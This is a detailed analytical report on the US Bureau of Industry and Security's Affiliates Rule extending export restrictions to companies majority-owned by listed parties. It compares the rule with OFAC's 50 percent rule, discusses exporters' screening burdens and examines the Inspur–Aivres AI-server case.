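The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the earlier position sound clearer than it is. In the answers that apply during the suspension, BIS tells exporters that a listed party needs the licences in its entry "regardless of their location", and that branches are by definition part of the listed party. On a plain reading, that would have covered the Malaysian office all along.

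### Who stays outside

Ownership counts only downwards, from a listed company to the companies it owns, so the rule would not have covered Beijing SenseTime's parent and sister companies. A sister company is covered only if the listed company, alone or with other listed or covered companies, owns at least half of it. BIS advised exporters to be cautious with parent companies and warned that it might list them later.

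A group can take advantage of this when it needs equipment for a product that its listed subsidiary is developing. It can set up a new company to buy the equipment and make it a sister company of the listed subsidiary instead of having that subsidiary own it.

US companies are also outside the rule, even if a listed party owns all their shares. BIS does not put US persons on the Entity List, and a sale from one American company to another inside the country is usually not an export. The American subsidiary would still need a licence to send restricted goods to its listed parent. OFAC's rule does cover US subsidiaries. Gibson Dunn says the rules differ because BIS wants to stop goods from being diverted abroad, while OFAC wants to freeze property.

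The rule also leaves a gap around listed addresses. BIS lists some addresses without naming any company there, usually because firms that register companies for clients or handle freight have diverted large volumes of goods from them. An exporter needs a licence if any party to the deal operates at such an address. But if a company registered there owns a factory elsewhere, the rule does not cover the factory unless the company is listed by name or already covered. BIS decided that such a factory did not necessarily present the same danger.

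BIS left two of its other lists out of the rule. The Unverified List names companies whose use of American goods BIS could not check, for reasons outside the US government's control. A subsidiary may never have received those goods, so BIS thought it unfair to assume that the same problem applied. The other list covers parties under denial orders, who are barred from taking part in exports of items subject to the EAR. BIS has a separate procedure for extending these orders to a related company, which gives the company notice and a chance to respond first. BIS invited comments on whether to add these lists later and whether 50 percent was too high.

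The Affiliates Rule leaves a less obvious gap for companies owned by military organisations. The EAR restricts sales to foreign armed forces and many organisations that support them, whether or not BIS has named them, and Troutman Pepper Locke observes that the vast majority are unnamed. But the rule counts only the shares of those on the Military End-User List. Sales to a company wholly owned by an unnamed military organisation therefore need a licence under these provisions only if the company itself meets the definition of a military end-user.

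The rule also excludes some lists that other departments keep, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. For example, SenseTime Group Limited's presence on the Treasury list would not by itself bring its wholly owned subsidiaries under the Affiliates Rule.

### The same count as OFAC, with a different effect

Under its earlier guidance on the sanctions over Russia and Ukraine, OFAC did not add the stakes of several owners together. It reversed this in August 2014, as Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* describes. After that, it treated a company as blocked if, for example, two blocked persons each owned 25 percent of it. BIS based its guidelines on the 2014 version and removed the references to property, but the consequences of reaching 50 percent are quite different under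 the two agencies' rules.

| | BIS's Affiliates Rule | OFAC's 50 percent rule for blocked persons |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Sending the company items subject to the EAR, to the extent its listed owners' entries require | Almost any dealing with the company or its property |
| Who must comply | Anyone, in any country, who exports, re-exports or transfers such items | US persons everywhere, and anyone acting within the United States |
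| What happens to the company's assets | Nothing | US persons holding them must freeze and report them |
| Which owners count together | Parties on the Entity List, on the Military End-User List and under certain sanctions programmes | Blocked persons |
| US subsidiaries | Not covered | Covered |

If a Chinese server maker on the Entity List owns half of a Malaysian data-centre company, a distributor in Singapore needs a BIS licence to send the Malaysian company an American network switch, even though neither the distributor nor the buyer is American. A New York bank can still lend the Malaysian company money, provided the loan does not finance an unlawful export, and a Texas company can buy its services. If OFAC had blocked the Chinese owner instead, the bank would have to freeze the Malaysian company's account, and the Texas company would have to stop dealing with it.

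In that case OFAC's rule might not stop the Singapore distributor, if no American took part and the deal did not pass through the United States. BIS presents its own licence requirement for sanctioned parties as a backstop for such sales, because it keeps jurisdiction over the switch wherever it goes, which is why it wanted the two ownership tests to match.

BIS and OFAC don't count ownership in completely the same way. Gibson Dunn describes a company in which an Entity List party owns 20 percent, a party on the Military End-User List owns 20 percent and a sanctioned person owns 10 percent. BIS adds the three stakes together, reaches 50 percent and restricts the company. OFAC counts only the sanctioned person's 10 percent and does not block it. OFAC can also block a company that BIS's Affiliates Rule does not cover, because BIS counts sanctioned persons only under the programmes it has chosen.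 This can happen if one sanctioned owner with 30 percent falls under a chosen programme and another with 20 percent does not.

OFAC's permission also does not replace BIS's. In Gibson Dunn's example, a sanctioned person owns 50 percent of a company and an Entity List party owns 10 percent. Even if OFAC has issued a general licence that lets Americans deal with the company, an exporter would still need BIS's permission to send it goods, because of the Entity List party's stake.

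The fifty-percent test, which BIS borrowed from OFAC, suits OFAC's purpose better. OFAC wants to deprive sanctioned people of wealth, and someone who owns half of a company has a large claim on its wealth. BIS is concerned with where a machine goes and who uses it. Half ownership makes it more likely that a listed company can get the machine, but a customer or a former manager may be able to get it without owning any shares.

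### Asking to be excluded

A covered company can ask the End-User Review Committee to modify its owner's entry so that the restrictions do not apply to the company. The committee can also exclude one affiliate, or all the affiliates of one listed party, on its own initiative. Either way, it has to find that the excluded companies do not pose a significant risk of diverting goods to the listed owner.

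The Affiliates Rule reverses the case-by-case approach that BIS promised in 2008. A subsidiary is restricted by default and has to request an exemption. A single department can block that request, as it can block a removal from the list.

A harmless division of a large group would have the strongest case for an exclusion. Axelrod had worried about this kind of company before the rule appeared. Troutman Pepper Locke expects BIS to overlook unintended consequences regularly, because it cannot study every business in the groups it lists, and thinks a strong compliance programme might win a company an exclusion. According to ArentFox Schiff, BIS said in its answers to questions about the rule that it would treat a covered hospital like any other company, so a hospital half owned by a listed organisation would also have to apply.

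Obtaining an exclusion might help a company less than it seems, because BIS records the exclusion inside the owner's entry on the Entity List. Many exporters refuse to deal with any name that appears there, and Gibson Dunn warns that a clerk may mistake the excluded company for a listed one.

### A short transition for some affiliates

BIS put the rule into effect on September 29, 2025, the day it released the text. Shipments already on their way to a covered company could continue if they arrived by October 29. BIS also issued a temporary general licence, which let exporters keep supplying some newly covered companies without applying for individual licences.

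The general licence let exporters send goods to covered companies in countries with close defence or security ties to the United States, such as Germany. It also let them supply joint ventures elsewhere, outside the most heavily sanctioned countries, if one partner was not itself covered and had its headquarters in the United States or one of those friendly countries. A Shenzhen factory owned half by a listed Chinese group and half by a German manufacturer would have qualified, but exporters would have needed an individual licence from the first day to supply a Shenzhen subsidiary that the Chinese group owned alone.

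The permission did not cover affiliates of sanctioned persons. It waived only the new ownership-based licence requirement, so exporters still had to apply if the product needed a licence for another reason.

BIS gave two end dates for it, November 28, 2025, in the document's introduction and December 1 in the regulation. Davis Polk presumed that the regulation's date would prevail. The discrepancy stopped mattering when BIS suspended the whole rule on November 10.

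### What 245 licence applications imply

BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year. It added 5 for foreign-made goods, 30 for affiliates of listed military end-users and 55 for affiliates of sanctioned persons, and subtracted 10 in the first year because of the temporary general licence. Those figures add up to 250, but BIS gave the total as 245, perhaps because it left out the 5 for foreign-made goods. It also expected 35 requests for exclusion a year.

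BIS expects very few licence applications relative to the number of companies involved. Gibson Dunn, whose sanctions and export enforcement practice Axelrod co-chairs, estimated that the rule brought thousands and potentially tens of thousands of additional companies under a licence requirement. If the number were 10,000, BIS would be expecting roughly one application a year for every 40 companies.

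One possible reason is that most of these companies buy little or nothing that is subject to the EAR. Borman's view that the great majority of export cases do not involve such affiliates supports this. Many exporters were also wary of listed companies' subsidiaries before September 2025, so some of the trade may already have stopped. If so, the rule changes rather little despite covering a great many companies.

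But the figure would also be low if the rule cut off a great deal of trade. An exporter who expects a refusal will find it simpler to drop the customer than to apply, and Troutman Pepper Locke described successful applications of this kind as increasingly rare. Gibson Dunn expected exporters, banks and freight forwarders to drop customers even where they could have sought a licence. BIS's count leaves out sales that suppliers give up without applying.

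BIS gave no calculations that would help to choose between these explanations. It produced the estimate to meet a legal duty to report paperwork, and the estimate does not measure how many sales the rule would prevent. When BIS suspended the rule, it stated in the Federal Register (2025) that the suspension would save 245 applications over the year, the same number it had estimated the rule would add. The figure for the suspension could hardly have come from experience, because the rule had been in force for six weeks and a government shutdown had halted most of BIS's licensing work during that time.

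The figures are least informative about the burden on exporters. BIS allows 29.4 minutes to complete an application, so 245 applications would take all exporters combined about 120 hours a year. That total excludes the time exporters spend tracing the owners of foreign customers, most of whom will not need a licence under the rule.

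## What the rule requires an exporter to find out

An exporter can check whether a customer is on the Entity List by searching for its name in the Consolidated Screening List, a free database that merges the lists of several US government departments. Even a small firm can do this in minutes. The search is not foolproof, since a company such as Inspur Electronic Information Industry has many names, but the exporter at least has a written entry to compare with the order form. BIS advises how closely to compare them. In one of its invented examples, an office on "Queens Street East" in Hong Kong counts as a match for one on Queens Road East.

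The companies that the Affiliates Rule covers are not on any such list. When BIS issued the rule, it acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer be complete. Exporters would still have to search it, and then trace the customer's ownership up to the ultimate parent.

### Liability without knowledge

Under strict liability, BIS can penalise an exporter for an unlicensed sale to a covered company even if the exporter did not know who owned it. What the exporter knew affects only the size of the penalty. BIS therefore wrote that exporters have an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a deal. It also required them to run a compliance programme suited to their risks, but did not say how much checking is enough when there is no sign of a listed owner. ArentFox Schiff placed that question near the top of its list of questions BIS had left open.

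The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, disputes the legal basis for strict liability. The EAR forbid anyone to "knowingly" supply a prohibited end-user, and BIS asserted strict liability only in its explanations of the rule. The council concedes that BIS may in practice have punished failures to check the public list without proof of knowledge. Its better argument is that ownership is different, because a careful exporter can always search a list but often cannot discover a hidden shareholder. Even so, few exporters would want to risk a penalty to test the council's position.

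### Red Flag 29 and the weaker warning

The rule added number 29 to the red flags that BIS publishes for exporters. It applies when an exporter knows that a customer has an owner on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or an owner that is itself covered. The exporter must then find out what percentage those owners hold. If it cannot, it needs a licence wherever a sale to the listed owner would need one, unless a licence exception applies. In effect, the exporter must treat a stake of unknown size as at least half.

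Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. The council worried that a rumour of a listed shareholder could force a company to halt a sale, and asked BIS to confirm that only credible evidence counts.

BIS also gave a weaker warning about customers in which listed parties hold a "significant" minority stake, or which share directors with a listed party. The exporter must inquire further to ensure that the goods are not destined for the listed party, but the connection alone does not mean it needs a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, objected that BIS had not defined "significant". OFAC's 50 percent rule doesn't use the term, so exporters have no earlier cases to go by.

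### Following one order

Suppose a distributor in California receives an order for network switches from Qinghe Data, an invented company in Hefei. An ordinary Chinese buyer can get this model without a licence. The distributor searches the Consolidated Screening List for Qinghe and finds nothing.

It then looks up Qinghe's shareholders. A server maker on the Entity List owns 30 percent, the founder owns 25 percent, and a private investment firm owns the other 45. The distributor now knows of a listed owner, so Red Flag 29 applies. It knows the server maker's direct stake, but not whether the server maker or another listed party owns a stake in the investment firm. If listed parties own at least half of that firm, its whole 45 percent counts and the total is 75. If they own less than half, none of it counts under OFAC's method, and the total stays at 30.

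The distributor asks Qinghe for documents and buys a report from a company that sells ownership data. If these show that two local families own the investment firm, the distributor has resolved Red Flag 29. The weaker warning remains, because a 30 percent stake is probably significant. The distributor should ask where Qinghe will install the switches and whether the server maker will use them. If the answers are satisfactory, the distributor can ship without a licence.

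If the documents instead show that the server maker owns 60 percent of the investment firm, the distributor needs a licence. It must also identify the other shareholders, because a listed party with even a tiny stake could make the terms stricter than those that apply to the server maker.

If the investment firm refuses to name its investors, the distributor can apply for a licence, naming the server maker, describing its searches and explaining why they failed. If BIS establishes that listed parties own less than half of Qinghe, it returns the application and says that no licence is required. ArentFox Schiff asked what would happen if BIS could not determine the percentage either, a case that BIS's guidance had not covered.

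The outcome is different if the distributor finds no listed shareholder. Suppose the founder owns 25 percent of Qinghe and the secretive investment firm owns 75. Red Flag 29 does not apply, because the distributor knows of no listed owner, so it can ship at its own risk. If it ships and the server maker turns out to own the investment firm, the distributor has broken the rule. Exporters therefore have some reason not to look too hard, since finding even a small listed stake would require them to stop and investigate, but the ban on deliberately avoiding facts limits this.

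Qinghe's owners may also sell their shares between orders. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), another business association, thought that a cautious exporter would have to recheck every customer before each shipment. BIS set no interval for repeating the check.

### What Chinese records reveal

China has an official public company register, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. Gibson Dunn describes its data as basic, often fragmented and incomplete, and subject to state limits on disclosure. Commercial search services are easier to use but draw on the same filings, so they have the same gaps and outdated entries. If an exporter finds the same shareholder in both, the second source is not independent confirmation of the first.

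The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that data vendors use different data sets and research methods, so two exporters could check the same customer and reach opposite conclusions. It also doubted that existing tools could find companies that reach 50 percent only when several listed owners' stakes are added together.

Information about private shareholders, such as Qinghe's investment firm, is harder to get. Gibson Dunn warns that Chinese companies could refuse to answer, citing data controls and laws against foreign sanctions. According to the National Foreign Trade Council, local authorities hold some business records that foreigners cannot always see. Taking such records abroad to support a US licence application can also create legal liability in the country they came from. The semiconductor association adds that authorities in some places may treat research into a customer's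 military ties as espionage. Because an innocent firm may also have good reasons to refuse, a refusal is weak evidence of a hidden listed owner.

The US government has better sources than exporters do, including classified intelligence, embassy reports and information from other governments. The rule would shift much of the work of identifying affiliates to companies that know less. Exporters have one advantage over BIS, since they can refuse to sell unless a customer answers their questions. That works better for a supplier whose product is hard to replace than for one selling ordinary switches.

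### How many companies the rule added

The best-known estimates of how many companies the rule covered come from businesses that sell ownership data and from associations that wanted the rule changed.

Before BIS issued the rule, Kharon looked for companies majority-owned by the 3,396 parties then on the Entity List. It found thousands in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Almost none of these companies had ever appeared on a government list. Kharon's estimate leaves out companies covered only through owners on the other lists.

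WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies and investors, published a larger figure three weeks after the rule took effect. It identified more than 20,000 Chinese companies that listed parties own directly or indirectly. About 1,300 parties on the Entity List have ties to China, so that is roughly 15 companies for each.

Both firms gain customers if exporters believe a name search would miss thousands of restricted companies, so their figures should be treated with caution. The figures could also be too low, because WireScreen works from open sources, which would not reveal a listed owner's well-hidden stake. The larger uncertainty is how many of the 20,000 ever buy anything subject to the EAR.

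The trade associations' figures add little independent evidence. The US-China Business Council also gave a figure of more than 20,000 Chinese companies, and probably took it from WireScreen. The National Foreign Trade Council put the worldwide total in the tens of thousands and mentioned estimates that the rule made the Entity List more than ten times as long. The semiconductor association put the total in the thousands, possibly tens of thousands. It cited the length of the lists, which include more than 13,000 sanctioned persons, but did not count the companies those persons own.

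Those sanctioned persons are most of the owners the rule counts, but they add less to an American exporter's work than their number suggests, because Americans already had to follow OFAC's rule.

### The cost of checking, and BIS's reply

BIS received 29 public comments on the rule. The US-China Business Council reported that data vendors were charging "substantial six-figure fees" for ownership screening. A large chipmaker can absorb such fees, but they could easily exceed a small distributor's profit on its sales to China. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) argued that start-ups and small and mid-sized companies, which it says make up 80 percent of its more than 1,200 members, often lack the legal staff for this work. Gibson Dunn expected screening to be particularly hard for distributors, resellers and sellers of bulk commodities, because they have so many different customers.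 A maker of specialised equipment with a few regular buyers would have an easier time.

The work is also easy to get wrong. In its comment, the US-China Business Council imagined a company owned 30 percent by one listed party and 25 percent by another. A third listed party owned half of that second owner. The council multiplied the stakes along the chain and got 42.5 percent, below the threshold. Under the rule, the second owner's full 25 percent counts, so the total is 55 percent and the company is covered.

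Commenters also expected exporters to refuse lawful sales. According to the council, suppliers had already halted shipments to Chinese hospitals with possible military ties because they could not establish who owned the hospitals. The goods ranged from MRI machines to basic laboratory reagents. The council named no hospital, so the scale is hard to judge. Some of these sales may not have needed a licence, because BIS chose not to apply the rule to hospitals owned by military organisations it has not named.

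BIS had anticipated the complaint about cost. It wrote that companies should already be tracing ownership to comply with OFAC's 50 percent rule, and that vendors sell the necessary data. It conceded that the work could take more time and money than searching a list, especially when a listed party is privately held.

This is a good answer for banks and large American exporters, since many of them already have the staff and software. It is also fair to small American firms that had only ever searched the Consolidated Screening List, because OFAC's rule already applied to them. But relying on that list alone was less risky when few of their Chinese customers were likely to be owned by sanctioned persons. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought companies could reuse their OFAC procedures, but would have to add checks for foreign-made products and for which of several owners was under the strictest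 terms. BIS's answer is weakest for foreign companies that trade in American goods without dealing with Americans. The semiconductor association expected many of them to avoid American products rather than keep investigating their customers.

The US-China Business Council proposed a safe harbour for exporters of non-sensitive goods who collect official registry records, a report from a reputable data provider and the customer's sworn statement that listed parties own less than half of it. If nothing contradicted these documents, the exporter could rely on them for a year. This would protect honest exporters, but it would also help a listed party that was willing to lie, because a shell company's director in China has little reason to fear prosecution for perjury in America. The National Foreign Trade Council instead asked BIS to publish a watchlist of known affiliates. BIS had said it might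 issue guidance on particular companies. A watchlist would spare thousands of exporters from repeating the same research, though under strict liability they would still have to look for affiliates that BIS had missed.

Companies also need time to prepare. The Business Software Alliance's *Request for Meeting Regarding the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026), sent in August on behalf of members including Microsoft and OpenAI, said that BIS has to issue detailed guidance before data providers can identify the affiliates. Screening vendors then have to add the affiliates to their products, and exporters have to test the results, according to the request. The alliance asked whether BIS still meant to let the rule take effect in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the date by only two months.

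Whatever happens in January, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from China or other countries of concern.

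## Inspur and its American affiliate Aivres

Aivres is a Silicon Valley company that builds AI servers with Nvidia's chips. In 2023, just after BIS put the Inspur group's parent company on the Entity List, Aivres was the wholly owned American sales unit of a Chinese server maker in the group. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, where some of it served Chinese internet companies. The US government has not accused Aivres of wrongdoing, and the Affiliates Rule would not have covered it.

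### The gap in the 2023 listing

Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory that made transistors for China's first satellite in 1970. It later specialized in servers, and in 2020 the Pentagon described it as controlled by the Chinese military. BIS listed Inspur Group on March 2, 2023, but left out most of its subsidiaries.

Later that month the Taipei Times reported that Inspur directly held shares in about 30 firms, in businesses from cloud computing to air transport. Some of those firms owned dozens more. Inspur's joint venture with Cisco, the American network equipment maker, was owned through three layers of companies. Intel, Nvidia and other suppliers could keep selling to affiliates like these without a licence.

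Officials at the White House and the Commerce Department knew about the gap, and people familiar with their discussions said that revised rules might take several weeks. But BIS took two years to list six more Inspur companies and two and a half years to issue a general rule. Inspur's joint ventures with Cisco and IBM may partly explain the delay. The two American firms had formed them so that their products could pass Chinese approvals and security checks more easily. A listing that covered every company at least half owned by Inspur could have restricted these ventures.

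### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

The New York Times later found that an Aivres sign had replaced the Inspur sign at the group's Silicon Valley office soon after the listing. The unit kept the same premises and workforce, according to a summary of the newspaper's findings in Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs*. In its interim report of August 2023, the group's main server company, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, whose shares trade in Shenzhen, called its wholly owned American distribution unit Aivres Systems. An earlier filing had called it Inspur Systems.

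The name change made no legal difference because BIS had not listed the American unit under either name. It may have mattered commercially, since a search of the Entity List for "Inspur" would have found the parent, while a search for "Aivres" would have found nothing.

In April 2024 the Shenzhen-listed server maker published its annual report for 2023, which no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations. The omission does not show whether the unit was sold, or to whom. In September 2026 a columnist on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.com wrote that Aivres had become a sister company of the server maker, so sanctions on Aivres would not hurt the server maker's shares.

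Asia Times presents these steps as an effort to preserve Inspur's access to Nvidia's chips. The order of events fits that reading, but Inspur may also have wanted to protect the Shenzhen company's shareholders from trouble in America. The annual report came out 17 months before the Affiliates Rule, but Inspur could have anticipated a similar rule because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already recommended a 50 percent test.

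In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added six Inspur companies to the Entity List. One was Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which had owned Aivres. The others were a Beijing unit, a software company, two companies in Hong Kong and one in Taiwan. BIS set a "policy of denial" for licence applications, which is stricter than the usual presumption of denial, and gave all six a footnote that extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made products.

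Aivres was not among them, probably because BIS does not put US persons on the Entity List, and a company incorporated in the United States is a US person.

### What the New York Times found

The New York Times published its investigation of Aivres on September 6, 2026. Its reporters reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and analysed trade data with ImportGenius, a company that specialises in it. According to Asia Times, they also visited sites in California and across Asia, and spoke to more than a dozen people from government and the technology industry.

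Traced exports of advanced technology from Aivres to Southeast Asia came to at least $5.6 billion over 23 months. Computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a licence for export to China, accounted for more than $3 billion. Aivres traded openly under its own name, and these exports were worth about 400 times as much as the diverted shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and China, which came to about $13.4 million. The two figures measure different things, since most of Aivres's exports may have stayed in Southeast Asia.

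Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told the newspaper that the company does not support the diversion of its products. He said Nvidia sells to well-known partners and works with them to ensure that all sales comply with US export controls. Inspur and Aivres did not respond. Federal officials had begun looking into Aivres's business, but it was unclear how far they had got.

In May 2026, Nvidia named Aivres among more than 20 companies starting full production of servers for its next generation of AI technology, according to the Liberty Times' *Huge Loophole in US Ban* (2026, in Chinese). Aivres also sold AI servers based on AMD's technology. AMD declined to comment.

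### Where the servers went

Summaries of the New York Times investigation differ on whether the servers ended up in China. The Free Press Journal says they went first to Southeast Asia and were then diverted to China. Its headline describes the entire $5.6 billion as technology sent to China.

The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, gives a fuller account that describes two supply chains. In the larger one, the equipment went to data centres and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which sell cloud computing to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An engineer in Beijing can use the internet to train a model on a server in Malaysia without the server ever entering China.

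This version is more likely to be right. The New York Times' summary, reproduced in AInauten's *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips*, describes Aivres as shipping chips "to feed China's leading" AI firms, which is consistent with remote use. Asia Times also writes that the servers "ultimately served Chinese customers".

The other supply chain did reach China. Maginfra, the state-owned company in Jinan, imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months, and over 1,500 of them were priced like high-end AI equipment. Price is only a rough guide to a server's contents, and the Liberty Times does not say these machines came from Aivres. Maginfra may also have had permission for some of its chips, given its reported US licence for Nvidia's H200.

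The New York Times found closer ties between Maginfra and Inspur than the shared office complex The Wire China had noticed. Several inventors on Maginfra's patents had worked for Inspur. Chinese universities, including some involved in defence research, had sought or obtained servers that Maginfra and Inspur had built with advanced chips. William George, head of research at ImportGenius, said the signs reminded him of a state-backed network for getting round export controls. Maginfra did not reply to the newspaper.

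An earlier Wall Street Journal report describes one case of the Southeast Asian trade. Aivres bought Blackwell chips from Nvidia and built them into servers. It then sold 32 racks, containing about 2,300 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to PC Gamer's summary of the report. The user was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care.

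The summaries conflict here too. Tom's Hardware places the servers in Jakarta, where the Indonesian company operated them and INF Tech rented their computing power. Lawyers considered this arrangement entirely legal. Moving the servers to Shanghai would have required a licence. Asia Times writes that some Aivres servers were diverted into China, and PC Gamer that the chips "made their way to China", but both seem to have confused the customer's location with the hardware's.

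There are stronger grounds to suspect physical diversion in the case of another Aivres customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its new Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that most of the chips came from the American branch of a Chinese company. A Tom's Hardware article, reposted by APH Networks as *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, identifies the supplier as Aivres. These sales probably overlap with the $5.6 billion, so adding the two totals would likely count some sales twice.

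American investigators opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Since then Aivres has needed a licence to supply Megaspeed, but it can still sell to other data-centre companies in the region on the same terms as any American exporter.

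### Another Chinese-owned buyer in California

Two days after the Megaspeed listing, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that Aivres and the San Jose data-centre company RiCloud AI were both Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. CBS used dozens of corporate filings and court records, and examined Nvidia's business relationships back to 2023.

RiCloud's parent is Yuxing InfoTech, a Chinese company. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that RiCloud is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", which gives it priority access to advanced chips, software and technical support. CBS also found that RiCloud's chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. This is weak evidence of a current tie to the military and is irrelevant to who owns the company.

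In its public filings, Nvidia counts sales to RiCloud as US sales. Some of the chips bought by the two California companies were later leased or resold to companies in Southeast Asia. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing.

The Affiliates Rule counts only the shares of listed parties, so a Chinese parent alone would not have brought RiCloud under it. Aivres is a better test of the rule because one of its reported owners is listed.

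### Inspur's one-third stake

If the Affiliates Rule were in force and Aivres were a foreign company, whether the rule covered Aivres would depend on its shareholders. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held a stake of about a third, but summaries of the report differ on whether the stake was in Aivres itself, as Asia Times says (giving 33 percent), or in its parent company, as PC Gamer says.

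If Inspur owns a third of Aivres directly, that third counts toward the 50 percent threshold, and other listed parties would need to own another sixth of Aivres to reach it. If Inspur instead owns a third of Aivres's parent, the counted share of Aivres is probably zero under OFAC's method, even if the parent owns all of Aivres. Other listed parties would need to own another sixth of the parent before any of the parent's stake in Aivres counted.

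It is unclear who owns the other two-thirds. Some Chinese commentators say China Greatwall Technology Group, which belongs to the central government, now fully controls Aivres, but Asia Times points out that they cite no official announcement. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Inspur's one-third stake, unless Inspur has sold its shares since November 2025 or the commentators mean something less than full ownership. Greatwall is not on the Entity List, so even if the commentators are right, its shares would probably not help bring Aivres under the rule.

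The result would be different if the missing owner were one of the six Inspur companies that BIS listed in 2025. A one-sixth stake would then be enough. News reports give some reason to wonder about this. The New York Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, and CBS says Chinese firms control both California buyers. But reporters often use such words loosely, and a company can control another without owning half of it.

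On the available evidence, Aivres is below the fifty-percent threshold. Inspur Electronic Information Industry, now a listed party, owned all of Aivres in August 2023, which would have put it far above the threshold.

### An American buyer and an American seller

The rule would not have covered Aivres even then, because it applies only to foreign companies. When Nvidia delivers chips to Aivres in California, the sale is usually not an export, so it needs no export licence.

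When Aivres ships a finished server to Jakarta, it is the exporter. The licence requirement under the Affiliates Rule depends on who owns the foreign companies that buy, handle or use the goods. Aivres would therefore have had to check who owns Indosat, but Inspur's shares in Aivres would have made no difference. A company in this position can buy American chips as a domestic customer and sell them abroad as an American exporter without its own ownership affecting whether a licence is required.

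The reduction in Inspur's stake therefore seems less important than press coverage suggests, because the rule would not have covered Aivres whether Inspur owned all of it or a third. The reduction could matter for any foreign companies that Aivres owns. If Inspur still held all of Aivres, it would indirectly own a Malaysian subsidiary of Aivres, and the rule would probably cover that subsidiary. The size of the stake would also matter if OFAC blocked Inspur, because OFAC's 50 percent rule does cover American companies.

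Under the ordinary export rules, Aivres still needs a licence to send Inspur anything that Inspur's entry covers, and it may not act as a front for Inspur in a deal that Inspur could not lawfully make itself. The unchanged offices and staff are a reason to investigate whether Aivres is acting as a front, but they don't prove it, since a sales unit that changes hands would normally keep both. Investigators would need something more direct, such as evidence that Inspur had placed or paid for the orders.

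### The warning about minority owners

Red Flag 29 requires an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner to find out how much of the customer listed parties own. This rule too concerns foreign customers, so Inspur's stake would not have triggered it when Nvidia sold chips to Aivres in California. Nvidia would have broken the law with those sales only if it had known, for example, that Aivres was going to export the chips illegally.

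If Aivres were in Singapore, the warning would have mattered. Nvidia would have known, at least from the press, that Inspur owned about a third of Aivres or its parent, and would have had to identify the other shareholders, which journalists have not managed to do. If Aivres had refused to name them, Nvidia would have needed a licence, even though the only known stake held by a blacklisted company was well below half.

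If Aivres had shown that the remaining shares belonged to unlisted owners, only BIS's weaker warning about significant minority stakes would have applied. Nvidia would have had to make sure that the servers were not meant for Inspur. A contract with an Indonesian telecoms company would have been strong evidence of that, and the Affiliates Rule would then have allowed the sale. Under guidance BIS issued in May 2026, however, Nvidia would still have needed a licence for Blackwell chips if Aivres's ultimate parent was based in China.

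## Control without majority ownership

Knowing that Inspur owns exactly a third of Aivres would not show whether it can tell Aivres what to build and whom to supply. A shareholder with a third of a company sometimes runs it, for instance because the owner of the other two-thirds leaves everything to its partner. The Affiliates Rule is based only on share ownership, while other signs of control, such as shared directors, come under BIS's weaker warning.

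### Who owns, votes, manages and benefits

Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits and usually one vote per share. A person's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the profits, because a company can issue shares with ten votes or none, and a shareholder can sign a proxy that gives the votes to somebody else. The directors and managers, who may own no shares, decide what the company buys. They may be buying machines for a customer who has paid in advance and will have sole use of them, but who holds no shares and has no seat on the board.

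In a small family firm, one person may fill all these roles. When different people fill them, a 50 percent rule can give odd results.

Suppose a listed server maker owns 49 percent of a Malaysian cloud company and a pension fund owns the other 51 percent. The fund only wants dividends, so it has agreed to let the server maker choose four of the seven directors. The rule does not cover the cloud company. If the server maker bought another 1 percent and gave up its right to choose directors, the rule would cover the company even though the server maker no longer controlled it.

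Ownership is hard to prove when a nominee holds shares in their own name for another person. Suppose a clerk in Singapore holds every share of a trading company but has promised a listed company to vote as it asks and pass on the dividends. BIS would very likely call the listed company an indirect owner, so an exporter who supplied the trading company without a licence would have broken the rule. But the company register names only the clerk, and the agreement is private.

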